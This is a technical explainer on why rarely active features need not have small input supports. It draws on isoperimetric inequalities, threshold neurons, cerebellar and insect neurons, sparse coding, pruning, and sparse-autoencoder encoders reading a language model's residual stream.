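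A small set can contain only a few internal edges, so most edges from its members lead out of it. Each of the four corners of a square has two neighbours, and each of the eight corners of an ordinary cube has three. In general, a set whose members average *m* neighbours inside the set must have at least 2ᵐ members.

To apply this to features, we count how many single-bit flips would change the feature's value on a given input *x*. *Discrete Isoperimetric Inequalities via Curvature* (2026) uses the term "pointwise sensitivity" for this count, *s*(*x*). Every edge in ∂*A* has exactly one active end, so adding up *s*(*x*) over all active inputs gives |∂*A*|. There are *p*2ⁿ active inputs, and dividing by that number gives

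$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(x) \mid \text{active}\big] = \frac{|\partial A|}{|A|} \ge \log_2(1/p)$$

When a feature that fires on one input in a thousand is active, on average at least about ten input bits could each switch it off if flipped.

The bound applies to the average over active inputs, so individual inputs can fall well below it. For example, a feature that is active when at least 13 of 14 bits are 1 is active on 15 of the 16,384 inputs, or 0.09 per cent, for which the bound is 10.1. When all 14 bits are 1, no single flip switches the feature off. On each of the other 14 active inputs, flipping any of the 13 ones switches it off. The average sensitivity over the 15 active inputs is therefore 14 × 13/15, or about 12.1.

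Equality holds only when the active inputs are exactly those with specified values on certain bits, so the feature is an AND of those bits or their negations. Ellis and colleagues also describe Ellis's 2011 proof that a set that comes close to equality must be close to a set of this kind. A rare feature of fair bits is therefore almost an AND if it is nearly as insensitive as possible.

The average sensitivity over all inputs equals the sum of the bits' influences, and the inequality implies that this sum is at least 2*p* log₂(1/*p*). For the AND of ten bits, the sum is about 0.02, while the average sensitivity over inputs where the feature is active is 10.

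### Rare inputs

These results assume that each bit is 1 half of the time. Suppose instead that each bit is 1 with some smaller probability *q*. The least likely pattern of *k* bits then has probability *q*ᵏ, so the minimum support becomes

$$k \ge \frac{\log(1/p)}{\log(1/q)}$$

If each bit is 1 on one input in a thousand, a feature that is active equally often needs only one bit, and a feature that is active on one input in a million needs two.

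The sensitivity bound weakens in the same way. For a feature that can't be switched off by turning a bit on, Ellis and colleagues' version of their inequality for such bits implies an average sensitivity on active inputs of at least log(1/*p*)/log(1/*q*). This bound is again one bit when *p* and *q* are equal.

We can represent a word token as a list with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, where the entry for the current word is 1 and the others are 0. If "Tuesday" makes up one token in 10,000, a feature that copies the "Tuesday" entry is active on one token in 10,000 and depends on that entry alone.

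The small support depends on this way of writing the input. Suppose the vocabulary has 131,072 (2¹⁷) words, and we number them and write each number in binary. Detecting "Tuesday" then takes all 17 bits, since changing any one of them gives a different word, but the firing rate is still one in 10,000.

A feature can therefore inherit its rarity from a rare input or build it by combining common ones. The feature for "Tuesday" inherits it. A feature that is active at the end of the phrase "as well as" builds it, because the words are common but the sequence is much less so. For an AND of independent inputs that are on with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_k$, the contributions add up:

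$$\log_2(1/p) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log_2(1/q_i)$$

A fair bit contributes 1 to this sum, and a word that occurs once in 1,024 tokens contributes 10. A feature that is active on one input in 1,024 could be the AND of ten fair bits (a support of ten), a copy of that word's entry (a support of one), or the AND of three fair bits and a word that occurs once in 128 tokens (a support of four). We can't determine its support from its firing rate alone.

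Comparing the feature's firing rate with those of its inputs helps show how many inputs it depends on, but less so when the inputs are correlated. If "Hong" and "Kong" only occurred together, the AND of the two would be as rare as either word, and we could not tell from the firing rate whether the feature depends on one word or both.

A rare feature can also have a large support without requiring several inputs to occur together. A feature that activates on any of 500 words, each occurring once in a million tokens, fires on 0.05 per cent of tokens and depends on 500 vocabulary entries. The Arabic-script feature in the one-layer transformer is probably closer to this case than to an AND, because many different tokens can each activate it.

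The neurons that compute an AND can also depend on inputs that the AND itself doesn't. In the universal-AND task, where a network has to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs, each neuron can depend on many inputs even though each AND depends on only two.

### A threshold neuron on Gaussian inputs

Neurons usually read real numbers instead of bits, and a single real number can have values of any rarity. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(*w*·*x* + *b*), where the coordinates of *x* are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The weighted sum *w*·*x* is then also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖*w*‖, the length of the weight vector. The neuron is active when this sum exceeds −*b*, so its firing rate is

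$$p = \Pr\big[Z > -b/\lVert w\rVert\big] = 1 - \Phi\big(-b/\lVert w\rVert\big)$$

Here *Z* is a standard normal variable and Φ(*t*) is the probability that *Z* is at most *t*. The activation rate depends only on the ratio of the bias to the length of the weight vector. If −*b* is three times ‖*w*‖, the neuron is active on 0.13 per cent of inputs, no matter how many of its weights are non-zero.

For example, one neuron might have a single non-zero weight of 1, and another might have 4,096 weights of 1/64 each. Both weight vectors have length one, since 4,096 × (1/64)² = 1. With a bias of −3, both are active on 0.13 per cent of inputs. Their values when active also have the same distribution, so on these data no statistic of a neuron's activity can show whether it depends on one coordinate or 4,096.

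The inputs that activate the two neurons look different. When either neuron is active, its weighted sum averages about 3.28. In the first neuron, this is the unusually high value of its one coordinate. In the second, the excess is spread over 4,096 coordinates that average about 0.05 each, far too little to notice in any one of them. Setting the first neuron's coordinate to zero always switches that neuron off, but setting one of the second neuron's coordinates to zero rarely switches the second off. The second neuron has a large support but doesn't rely much on any one coordinate, whereas the AND of ten bits depends on all ten.

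If we replace the Gaussian values with fair coin flips of +1 and −1, the neuron again needs at least ten inputs to be active. Suppose it has *k* equal weights of 1/√*k*, so that the weight vector still has length one, and the bias stays at −3. The largest possible weighted sum is √*k*, which exceeds 3 only when *k* is at least 10. With exactly ten weights, the neuron is active only if all ten inputs are +1, so it computes an AND and is active on one in 1,024 input patterns. With 4,096 weights, the sum is close to normal and the firing rate is again about 0.13 per cent. A neuron with one weight is never active, because a fair coin flip has no rare value for it to detect.

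Real activations are neither independent nor exactly Gaussian. If they are Gaussian but correlated, the standard deviation of *w*·*x* replaces ‖*w*‖ in the formula, which still doesn't include the number of non-zero weights. If a few coordinates occasionally have extreme values, the firing rate also depends on the neuron's weights on those coordinates.

### Granule cells and Kenyon cells

In some parts of the brain, anatomists can count a cell's inputs and physiologists can separately measure its activity. *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding* notes that granule cells, in the input layer of the cerebellum, are the most numerous neurons in the vertebrate brain and have an average of four excitatory inputs each. The inputs come from nerve fibres called mossy fibres. In the classic theory of David Marr and James Albus, granule cells help the brain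 tell similar patterns apart because they greatly outnumber the mossy fibres and few of them are active at once.

Having four inputs does not make a cell rarely active. If four independent fibres were each active half of the time, a granule cell would be active at least one time in 16, or about 6 per cent, which is more than the 5 per cent that Marr and Albus envisaged as a maximum. If the fibres were each active 10 per cent of the time and the cell needed all four, it would be active one time in 10,000.

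Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver (2017), in *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, varied the number of inputs and the level of activity in a model with about 180 mossy-fibre terminals and 480 granule cells. In the simpler version of the model, a granule cell with four inputs is active only if all four are, and one with 16 inputs is active only if at least 13 are. When each fibre has a 50 per cent chance of being active, independently of the others, a four-input cell is active 6 per cent of the time and a 16-input cell 1 per cent. When the chance is 90 per cent, the figures are 66 and 93 per cent. The number of inputs therefore doesn't determine which type of cell is active more rarely.

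Networks with few inputs per granule cell and networks with many had similar population sparseness when averaged over different levels of mossy-fibre activity, but they differed greatly in how well they supported learning. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort patterns into random categories, using either mossy-fibre or granule-cell activity. The classifier learned up to eight times as fast from granule cells with two to five inputs as from the mossy fibres. In one comparison, it learned more slowly from granule cells with 16 inputs than from the mossy fibres.

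Cells with many inputs share more of them, so their activity is more correlated. To test whether this correlation caused the slower learning, Cayco-Gajic and colleagues shuffled the granule-cell activity until its correlation matched that of the fibres, while leaving the firing rates and the population sparseness unchanged. Learning was then fast however many inputs each cell had. This is good evidence that, in the model, having few inputs per cell helped learning by reducing correlations rather than by making activity rarer.

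In a related theoretical study, *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017) calculated how the number of inputs per cell affects the dimension of a population's activity, roughly the number of independent ways the activity can vary. The dimension was highest at about the numbers of inputs observed in granule cells and in Kenyon cells, which have a similar role in the fruit fly's smell system. But dense wiring was better when supervised learning could adjust the input connections. Training usually adjusts these connections in artificial networks, so the advantage of small supports may not carry over to them.

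The best level of activity depended on the task in a way that the best number of inputs did not. Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, found that sorting random patterns into categories worked best when fewer than 10 per cent of the model's granule cells were active. Smoother tasks, such as predicting the movement of a two-joint arm, worked best with many more active. In every smooth task where they varied the number of inputs, a small number worked best.

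The error, and the level of activity that minimised it, were about the same whether cells read all 7,000 input neurons or only four. This required each input neuron to respond to a mixture of the task's three variables, so that a cell with four inputs could still depend on all three. When each input neuron encoded only one variable, sparse wiring performed much worse.

Recordings of granule cells have given very different levels of activity. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues cite imaging studies in which 50 to 66 per cent of the cells were active, far above the classic prediction. They caution that the fluorescent indicator in those studies was slow, so the figures cover a longer period than the window in which a granule cell adds up its inputs. Sylvester, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior*, also found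 that a significant fraction of granule cells in awake zebrafish were responsive at any given time.

By contrast, *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells* reports remarkably low firing rates in electrical recordings from single cells in awake mice that were not moving. It also argues that imaging can't yet measure these rates reliably. In *Granule cells reorient cortical manifolds to separate contexts but preserve their geometry*, Garcia-Garcia, Wójcik and colleagues (2026) imaged mice that had learned two tasks and found that 77 per cent of the granule cells they tracked responded reliably in both. They tracked only cells with detectable activity on both days, so this figure doesn't measure the share of all granule cells that are active. The studies probably disagree partly because of their methods and partly because of what the animals were doing, since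 a cell with four inputs can fire rarely at rest and often during movement.

Kenyon cells in the fruit fly have about seven inputs each, not many more than granule cells, but only 5 to 10 per cent of Kenyon cells respond to an odour. Rajagopalan and Assisi (2020), in *Effect of Circuit Structure on Odor Representation in the Insect Olfactory System*, note that each locust Kenyon cell receives input from about half of the projection neurons, which carry odour signals, compared with about 5 per cent in the fly. They still describe Kenyon cell firing as sparse, and attribute this to a high firing threshold and to inhibition from other neurons.

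Experiments on flies have changed activity by altering that inhibition. *A single GABAergic neuron mediates feedback of odor-evoked signals* reports that more Kenyon cells fired in response to odours when researchers blocked the cells' receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA, or reduced GABA production in the neuron that inhibits them. The number of inputs seems to be controlled separately. In *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body*, researchers changed the ratio of projection neurons to Kenyon cells during development, but the Kenyon cells still grew about the same number of claws, the endings through which they receive their inputs.

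## When training for rare activity also yields small supports

Neither property implies the other, but the patterns that Olshausen and Field trained on natural scenes were both rarely active and mostly small. This result probably encouraged people to treat the two properties as one, so it matters which part of the experiment made the patterns small.

### An objective with no term for locality

The model treats an image *I* as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$ that changes from image to image. Training minimises

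$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over all pixels. The second is a penalty on activity. In it, σ is a scaling constant and *S* grows with the size of the coefficient. The main experiment used *S*(*u*) = log(1 + *u*²). The absolute value |*u*|, which gives the L1 penalty, led to similar results. Training also keeps the variance of each coefficient constant, so that rescaling can't lower the penalty.

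The penalty depends only on the coefficients. The patterns affect only the reconstruction error, which, as in a sparse autoencoder, does not change if we rotate the images and the patterns together. Suppose we replace every image with a rotated version in which each number is a mixture of all 256 pixels. The best patterns for the new images are the old patterns after the same rotation. They will typically cover the whole square, but every coefficient keeps its value on every image, so the features are just as rarely active. The objective therefore can't favour small patterns over large ones, and if training produces small patterns, the cause must be some property of the images.

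Olshausen and Field give the same explanation, writing that the result should not be surprising because natural scenes contain localised, oriented structure. Even on natural scenes, the patterns that represent slow changes in brightness spread over much of the square, although the same penalty applied to their coefficients.

A pattern is what a coefficient adds to the reconstruction, so it corresponds to a decoder direction. By the strict definition, the input support, meaning all the pixels that affect the coefficient, can be larger than the pattern. This is because coefficients with overlapping patterns compete in this model, so a pixel outside a pattern can affect its coefficient by changing a competing one. In practice, the region where a single spot of light produces a response is slightly smaller than the pattern. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient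 coding*, explain that the activity penalty makes each unit more selective about what it responds to. The penalty therefore directly affects the measured receptive field, but its effect is slight compared with that of the images.

### What natural scenes supply

The same penalty can lead to either small or large patterns. An image patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 pixels, so a set of 256 patterns of length one, all at right angles to each other, can rebuild any such patch perfectly. In one such set, each pattern is a single pixel. In another, the patterns are stripes and checks with a value of 1/16 or −1/16 on every pixel.

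An image with one bright spot, a single pixel of brightness 1, needs one coefficient of 1 in the single-pixel set, for an L1 penalty of 1. In the striped set it needs all 256 coefficients at a magnitude of 1/16, for a penalty of 16. For an image that is one of the striped patterns, the penalties are swapped. Training with this penalty would therefore produce single-pixel features for images made of a few spots and striped features for images made of a few striped patterns. If each image contains three randomly chosen elements, each feature is active on 3/256 of the images, or about 1.2 per cent, in both cases, but its support is one pixel in the first case and all 256 in the second.

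Olshausen and Field made much the same comparison when they tested their algorithm on artificial images. They built one set of images from independent pixels, most of them close to zero, and another from gratings (regular waves of light and dark) whose strengths they drew in the same way as the pixel values. The algorithm recovered single pixels from the first set and gratings that span the whole patch from the second. Training for rare activity therefore doesn't produce small supports on images built from a few gratings.

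Natural scenes are more like the spots than the gratings because they contain edges, each a sudden change at one place. Building an edge from gratings takes many of them at different frequencies, with their phases aligned so that they all change together at the edge. A small edge-shaped pattern represents the same edge with one coefficient, so the penalty is smaller.

Correlations between pairs of pixels don't reveal this alignment, because they determine how much of each frequency an image contains but not the phases. To demonstrate this, Olshausen and Field generated new images that matched statistics of an image of squiggly lines. The lines were not reproduced when the new images matched the statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, but they were when the images matched the statistics of whole 3-by-3 blocks.

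Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most, using only pairwise correlations. On 8-by-8 patches of natural scenes, its components spread over the whole patch. Olshausen and Field note that images with the same frequencies as natural scenes but random phases, and so no edges, give components that look identical to these. The structure that makes small patterns efficient is therefore in relations among three or more pixels.

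### Controlling the two properties separately

Hoyer's method extends non-negative matrix factorisation and can constrain components and amounts separately. The standard version approximates each image as a sum of component images multiplied by amounts, and allows no negative numbers in either. Because components can't cancel each other, the standard version seemed a natural way to find the parts of objects. On CBCL, a collection of 2,429 small photographs of faces, it found components that resemble mouths, noses and eyes.

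The method's early proponents held that a parts-based code needs sparseness both in the components and in how much of each is used. They contrasted the method with a version of independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components. That version gives face components that each cover only part of the face. These components have small supports but aren't rarely active, because rebuilding any one face takes all of them, in combinations that partly cancel.

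Hoyer's extension fixes his measure of sparseness at a chosen value for the components, the amounts or both. The constraint on amounts applies to each component separately across all images, so it controls how rarely that component is active. He applied the extension to the CBCL and ORL face collections and to patches of natural scenes filtered roughly as the retina does.

| Images | Constraint | Components |
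|---|---|---|
| CBCL faces | None | Parts of faces |
| CBCL faces | Component sparseness 0.8 | Parts of faces |
| CBCL faces | Component sparseness 0.2 | Global |
| CBCL faces | Activity sparseness 0.8 | Global, like whole-face prototypes |
| ORL faces | None | Global |
| ORL faces | Component sparseness raised from 0.5 to 0.75 | Change from global to local |
| Natural scenes | None | Round blobs |
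| Natural scenes | Activity sparseness 0.85 | Oriented edges and lines |

If a component of 19 by 19 pixels, the size of the CBCL photographs, were equally bright on some pixels and black elsewhere, a sparseness of 0.8 would mean that it covered 21 of its 361 pixels. A sparseness of 0.2 would mean that it covered about 237. For the amounts, a sparseness of 0.8 would mean that a component was equally active in about 114 of the 2,429 photographs, or just under 5 per cent, and inactive in the rest.

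On the CBCL faces, requiring rare activity had the opposite effect to requiring small components. Hoyer explains that requiring rare activity forces each component to represent more of the image. If a component can contribute to only one photograph in 20, few components are available for any one face, and together they must represent all of it. Faces in similar positions also resemble each other, so a whole-face prototype approximates many of them fairly well.

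On natural scenes, a similar constraint on activity produced edges and lines, even though nothing constrained the size of the components. A patch of a natural scene has nothing like the whole-face prototype, because edges appear at many positions and angles and in many combinations. The difference between the face and natural-scene results is the clearest evidence that the link between rare activity and small support depends on the data.

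The standard method's different results on the two collections of faces also suggest that the data matter. Hoyer cites earlier researchers who attributed the difference mainly to the ORL photographs being less well aligned than the CBCL ones. A small component can represent the eyes only if they are at nearly the same pixels in every photograph.

An activity penalty can also enlarge features that would otherwise be small. Hoyer, in *Non-negative sparse coding*, made images of 3 by 3 pixels from ten features: the six possible single bars and the four possible double bars, each made of two adjacent single bars. Factorisation without a penalty found the six single bars when it had six components. These rebuild every image perfectly, so adding the double bars couldn't reduce the error. With ten components, it didn't even find all the single bars. With ten components and an activity penalty, it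 found all ten features.

If every component has length one, representing a double bar of brightness 1 takes two single-bar components in amounts of √3 each, which add up to about 3.46. One double-bar component can represent the same image in an amount of √6, or about 2.45. The penalty on that image is therefore 29 per cent lower with one active feature whose support is six pixels than with two whose supports are three pixels each.

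### Recovering known components

Faces are an awkward test because nobody knows their true components. Spratling (2006), in *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, used images with known components instead. His standard task uses 8-by-8-pixel images in which each of the 16 possible horizontal and vertical bars appears with probability 1/8. The pixel where two bars cross is no brighter than the rest of the bars, so the image isn't an exact sum of its bars.

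He compared Hoyer's constraints on the components (at 0.5), on activity (at 0.7) and on both. With 100 training images and 32 components available, the constraint on components recovered an average of 15.7 of the 16 bars over 25 trials, and both constraints together recovered all 16. With 400 images, both versions found every bar in every trial. The activity constraint alone reliably found all the bars in this task only when the number of components was exactly 16.

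The activity sparseness of 0.7 that Spratling imposed was close to the 0.68 that Hoyer's measure gives for a bar equally active in one eighth of 400 images. The component setting of 0.5 was less accurate, because a clean bar, which covers 8 of the 64 pixels, has a sparseness of 0.74. The activity constraint may have done worse with 32 components because the 16 surplus ones also had to be active at the required rate.

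Even when the true components are small and rarely active, whether training for rare activity recovers them depends on how the training limits activity. On the same images, training with a penalty on total activity, but no fixed activity level for each component, recovered all 16 bars in every trial with 400 images and 32 components. Another activity-based method did poorly.

Spratling also tested bars that differed in width and frequency. The images had 16 by 16 pixels, and each direction had seven bars one pixel wide and one bar nine pixels wide. Horizontal bars appeared with probability 1/8 and vertical ones with probability 1/32. No combination of Hoyer's settings recovered all the components, since one setting can't fit both a bar of 16 pixels and a bar of 144. The only factorisation method that found all 16 bars was the one that penalises total activity, and it did so in one trial of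 25. A neural network in which units compete for inputs, with no sparseness constraint of either kind, found them all in 18 trials.

These results led Spratling to doubt the face parts too. On the bars, several factorisation methods learned random subsets of a bar's pixels instead of the whole bar. He argues that the face parts are also arbitrary pieces of larger patterns, produced by the constraints and not by evidence in the photographs. His competitive network learned whole average faces from the same CBCL collection. The bars results show that a method can produce small components even when the true components are larger, but they don't prove that eyes and mouths are the wrong components for faces.

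### Small supports without an activity penalty

Networks can also develop small receptive fields when nothing in their training limits activity. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a network with 100 hidden neurons, each connected to all 784 pixels of an artificial image. They made each image by drawing smooth random values from a Gaussian distribution and passing them through a function that levels off at both ends. When the input to that function is strong enough, most pixels end up near one of two values, and the edges between light and dark regions are sharp. The network had to distinguish images with small regions from images with large ones.

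It was right more than 98 per cent of the time. About half of the neurons had large weights only in one small region of the image, while the rest had wave-like weights that spanned the image.

Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same pairwise correlations but no sharp edges. The network was only slightly less accurate, but none of its neurons had localised weights. This matches what Olshausen and Field found with principal components, although this network learned to classify images rather than reconstruct them.

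The hidden neurons in the main experiments were not rarely active. Their activation function was a smooth S-shaped curve that passes through zero, so their output was almost never exactly zero. Localised weights also appeared when Ingrosso and Goldt used ReLU.

They traced the effect to a particular term in the learning equation for a single neuron. In simplified form, the average change in the weights *w* is

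$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \alpha\, C w + \beta\, \Delta T(w, w, w)$$

where *C* contains the correlations between pairs of pixels, and Δ*T* contains the correlations among four pixels that pairs don't explain. The full equation averages such terms over the two classes of image, and α itself changes with the weights. In these images, the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance between them. Multiplying a wave by such a matrix *C* only changes its height, so the first term leads to weights made of a few waves. For Gaussian data, Δ*T* is zero and waves are all the neuron can learn. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the second term from the equation, the weights did not localise even on images with sharp edges.

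Lufkin and colleagues worked out more precisely which data have this effect. They studied a single ReLU neuron without a bias, on data in which every input *x* is as likely as its negative −*x*. Such a neuron is active on half of all inputs whatever its weights are, because *w*·*x* is positive for one of *x* and −*x* and negative for the other. Any localisation therefore occurs without the neuron becoming rarely active.

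Their condition concerns the kurtosis of individual pixel values. A pixel's kurtosis is the average fourth power of its deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3, and excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. Excess kurtosis is lowest, at −2, for a pixel that is always 1 or −1 with equal probability. It is positive for heavy-tailed pixels, which are usually near zero and occasionally extreme.

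Early in training, each weight grows according to how strongly the pixels around it correlate with the neuron's weighted sum. With sufficiently negative excess kurtosis, this growth is more than proportional, so a region where the weights happen to be slightly larger outgrows the rest and becomes a localised bump. With positive excess kurtosis, growth is less than proportional, and the weights flatten out or form waves. The analysis assumes that distant pixels are nearly independent and that the statistics are the same at every position.

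Simulations supported this. Across 30 random starting points, the inverse participation ratio was close to its maximum of 1 when the excess kurtosis was negative enough, and near 0 when the excess kurtosis was positive. For one type of data, the equations predicted exactly where the bump would form in 26 of 28 runs. The pattern was less consistent in networks with several neurons and trainable output weights, where some neurons remained wave-like even on favourable data.

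Non-Gaussian data alone are not enough to produce small supports. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a single neuron learns weights that form a sine wave across the whole input if the data have an elliptical distribution, one whose contours of equal probability are ellipses. Some elliptical distributions have very heavy tails and are far from Gaussian. In simulations with three elliptical distributions, the learned weights differed from the best-fitting sine wave by 4 to 10 per cent.

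Localisation also depends on the learning method. ICA produced localised components on data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, for which the theory predicts no localisation in the networks it describes. ICA makes its outputs as non-Gaussian as possible, whether their kurtosis is high or low.

### Small supports from pruning

Removing a network's weaker connections can also give it small receptive fields. In iterative magnitude pruning, researchers train a network, delete the smallest weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and repeat. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied ten rounds to fully connected networks that classify small photographs from ImageNet. Each round removed 30 per cent of the remaining weights, which left 2.8 per cent of the original weights at the end. The remaining weights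 of many neurons formed compact patches.

Pruning guarantees that each neuron has few weights on average, but not that those weights are close together. Compared with pruning in ten rounds, random pruning to the same level left the weights much more scattered, and pruning by size in a single step gave noisier, less compact patches. When the training images were Gaussian copies of the photographs, with the same means and pairwise correlations, even ten rounds produced no compact patches, so the arrangement of the weights also depended on the images.

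Redman and colleagues see a tension between their results and Lufkin and colleagues' kurtosis condition, because the weights in their networks were localised even though the kurtosis of the neurons' weighted sums was above 3. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, since Lufkin and colleagues' condition is about the values of single pixels, and they argue that the kurtosis of the weighted sum is a poor guide to localisation. They tested the condition only on synthetic data, so it is still unclear how far it applies to photographs.

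### Where a preference for single inputs enters

The rotation argument also applies to the fully connected networks that Ingrosso and Goldt trained. If we rotate all the inputs and the starting weights the same way, every weighted sum stays the same throughout training. The starting weights were drawn independently from a Gaussian, so they were equally likely to point in any direction. Nothing in the network singles out the pixels, so the localised weights must reflect something special about pixels in the data.

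Other methods do single out the input coordinates. A convolutional network connects each unit to a small patch by design. Non-negative factorisation depends on the axes because a rotation can turn positive numbers into negative ones. Pruning also depends on the coordinates because it deletes individual weights. An L1 penalty on the weights is 9 for the vector (4, 2, 2, 1) but 5 for its rotated version (5, 0, 0, 0), whereas an L1 penalty on activity is the same for both.

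The evidence therefore suggests that training for rare activity yields small supports only when the data consist of small, rare elements, as natural scenes largely do. Otherwise, small supports have to come from the architecture, a constraint on the weights or some other part of the training.

A recent experiment with sound penalised both activity and weights in the same networks. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, trained recurrent networks to recognise spoken digits from 700 input channels, ordered by sound frequency. When every neuron could receive input from all the channels, the trained weights stayed spread across the frequency range. Adding an L1 penalty on the input weights drove most of them to zero, and the remaining weights clustered in limited frequency bands, which differed between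 neurons. In one representative network, 26 neurons lost all their input from the sound.

The bands were still broad and overlapping, and lay mostly at frequencies where the recordings had a lot of activity. The penalty improved accuracy on new recordings, but networks in which Adorante and colleagues had assigned each neuron a band of 74 neighbouring channels in advance were more accurate. That advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the channels, which left each neuron with the same number of inputs but no longer from neighbouring frequencies.

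All of these networks, including those whose weights stayed broad, also had an L1 penalty on activity. This penalty applied to the layer's average activity, so it did not necessarily make individual neurons fire rarely. Still, the activity penalty did not confine the neurons to narrow frequency bands, and the penalty on input weights did so only partly.

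## Why a rarely active dictionary feature reads from the whole residual stream

The small, rare elements that make up natural scenes each cover only a few pixels. In a language model's residual stream, the elements are directions that earlier layers write to, and each direction may involve many of the stream's coordinates. A dictionary feature that detects such a direction will usually have a weight on nearly every coordinate, even if the feature is rarely active.

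### How the weights spread

Rotating the residual stream and the autoencoder's weights together leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss is no lower for features that read few coordinates. Weights are then dense by default, because researchers usually start training from random weights, which are all non-zero, and almost no directions in a 2,048-dimensional space have a zero coordinate.

If a language model stored each of its features along one coordinate, a sparse autoencoder would probably find those single coordinates, just as Olshausen and Field's algorithm found single pixels in images built from independent pixels. But a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates has only 4,096 directions along its axes, counting positive and negative separately, so a dictionary of 32,768 features could place at most one in eight of its features along an axis.

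This count rules out single coordinates for most features, but not small supports in general. The 2,048 coordinates form about 2.1 million pairs, so every feature could have its own pair. The drawback would be overlap between features. Suppose each of the 32,768 features has two weights of equal size, positive or negative, on a random pair. Each coordinate then belongs to about 32 features, so a typical feature shares a coordinate with about 62 others and has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with each of them.

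Random dense directions have the same average squared cosine as directions with tiny supports, but the overlap is spread over all pairs, so a typical pair has a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. A threshold can remove many small false signals more easily than one false signal half as large as the true signal. Tiny supports would therefore work well only if features that share a coordinate rarely occurred together.

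Overlap also affects the encoder. If we split the activation vector *x* into decoder directions $d_j$ with values $z_j$, as we did for virtual weights, and leave aside the bias and the reconstruction error, feature *i* computes

$$w_i \cdot x = z_i\,(w_i \cdot d_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(w_i \cdot d_j)$$

The encoder direction $w_i$ recovers $z_i$ exactly only if its dot product is 1 with feature $i$'s decoder direction and 0 with the decoder direction of every other feature present.

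A stream with three coordinates might have four features, with decoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Feature 1 writes only to the first coordinate, but features 2 and 3 write to it as well, so feature 1's encoder has to read the other two coordinates to cancel their contributions. Its weights (1, *a*, *b*) must satisfy 0.6 + 0.8*a* = 0 and 0.6 + 0.8*b* = 0, which gives (1, −0.75, −0.75).

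| Features present | Activation vector | Sum with weights (1, 0, 0) | Sum with weights (1, −0.75, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 2 | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Feature 2 at 3 | (1.8, 2.4, 0) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Feature 1 at 2, feature 2 at 3 | (3.8, 2.4, 0) | 3.8 | 2 |
| Feature 4 at 1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | −1.05 |
| Feature 1 at 2, feature 4 at 1 | (2, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 0.95 |

An encoder that reads only one coordinate mistakes a strong feature 2 for feature 1. The encoder that reads all three coordinates gets both features right, even when they occur together. Its direction is about 47 degrees from feature 1's decoder direction.

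With only three weights, an encoder that reads feature 1 and cancels features 2 and 3 cannot also cancel feature 4. When feature 4 is present alone, the sum is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, which is the correct output. When feature 4 occurs with feature 1, the encoder underestimates feature 1 by about half. In 2,048 dimensions, an encoder can exactly cancel at most 2,047 independent directions, far fewer than the number of other features in the dictionary. It does best to cancel those that often occur with its own feature.

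Cancellation also amplifies noise. The weights (1, −0.75, −0.75) have length 1.46, so independent noise in the three coordinates affects the sum 1.46 times as much as it would with weights (1, 0, 0). A trained encoder will therefore tend to balance removing overlap against limiting noise.

If a feature's decoder direction already covers every coordinate, cancelling overlap with other features changes the encoder's weights without adding any coordinates. The cancelling matters more for the minority of features that lie along an axis, because it makes their encoders also read from coordinates off that axis.

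Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, found signs of this cancellation in trained dictionaries. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. When they forced each encoder direction to equal its decoder direction, with length one and no bias, features that were often strongly active together ended up nearly at right angles. When the encoder could differ from the decoder, the decoder directions of such features tended to overlap positively, but the products $w_i \cdot d_j$ stayed close to zero, so the encoders largely cancelled the overlap. These are tendencies across many pairs, and Costa and Tolooshams caution that they don't establish exact cancellation for every combination of active features.

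### Where the rarity comes from

A feature can become active much less often without any change to its encoder weights. Suppose feature 1 in the example is present on one token in 100, with a strength equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With weights (1, −0.75, −0.75) and no bias, its encoder is active on about one token in 100. With a bias of −0.9, it is active only when the strength exceeds 0.9, or on about one token in 1,000. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.9 has the same effect on the firing rate. TopK limits how often each feature is active without a bias or threshold, by keeping only the k largest activations.

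The bias can also compensate for overlap. If feature 2 has an average strength of 0.5 on tokens where feature 1 is active, an encoder with weights (1, 0, 0) will overestimate feature 1 by 0.3 on average, and a bias of −0.3 corrects this. Costa and Tolooshams closely predicted the learned biases from this kind of average in dictionaries that tied each encoder direction to its decoder direction. Unlike the weights on the other coordinates, though, a bias can't correct the error token by token.

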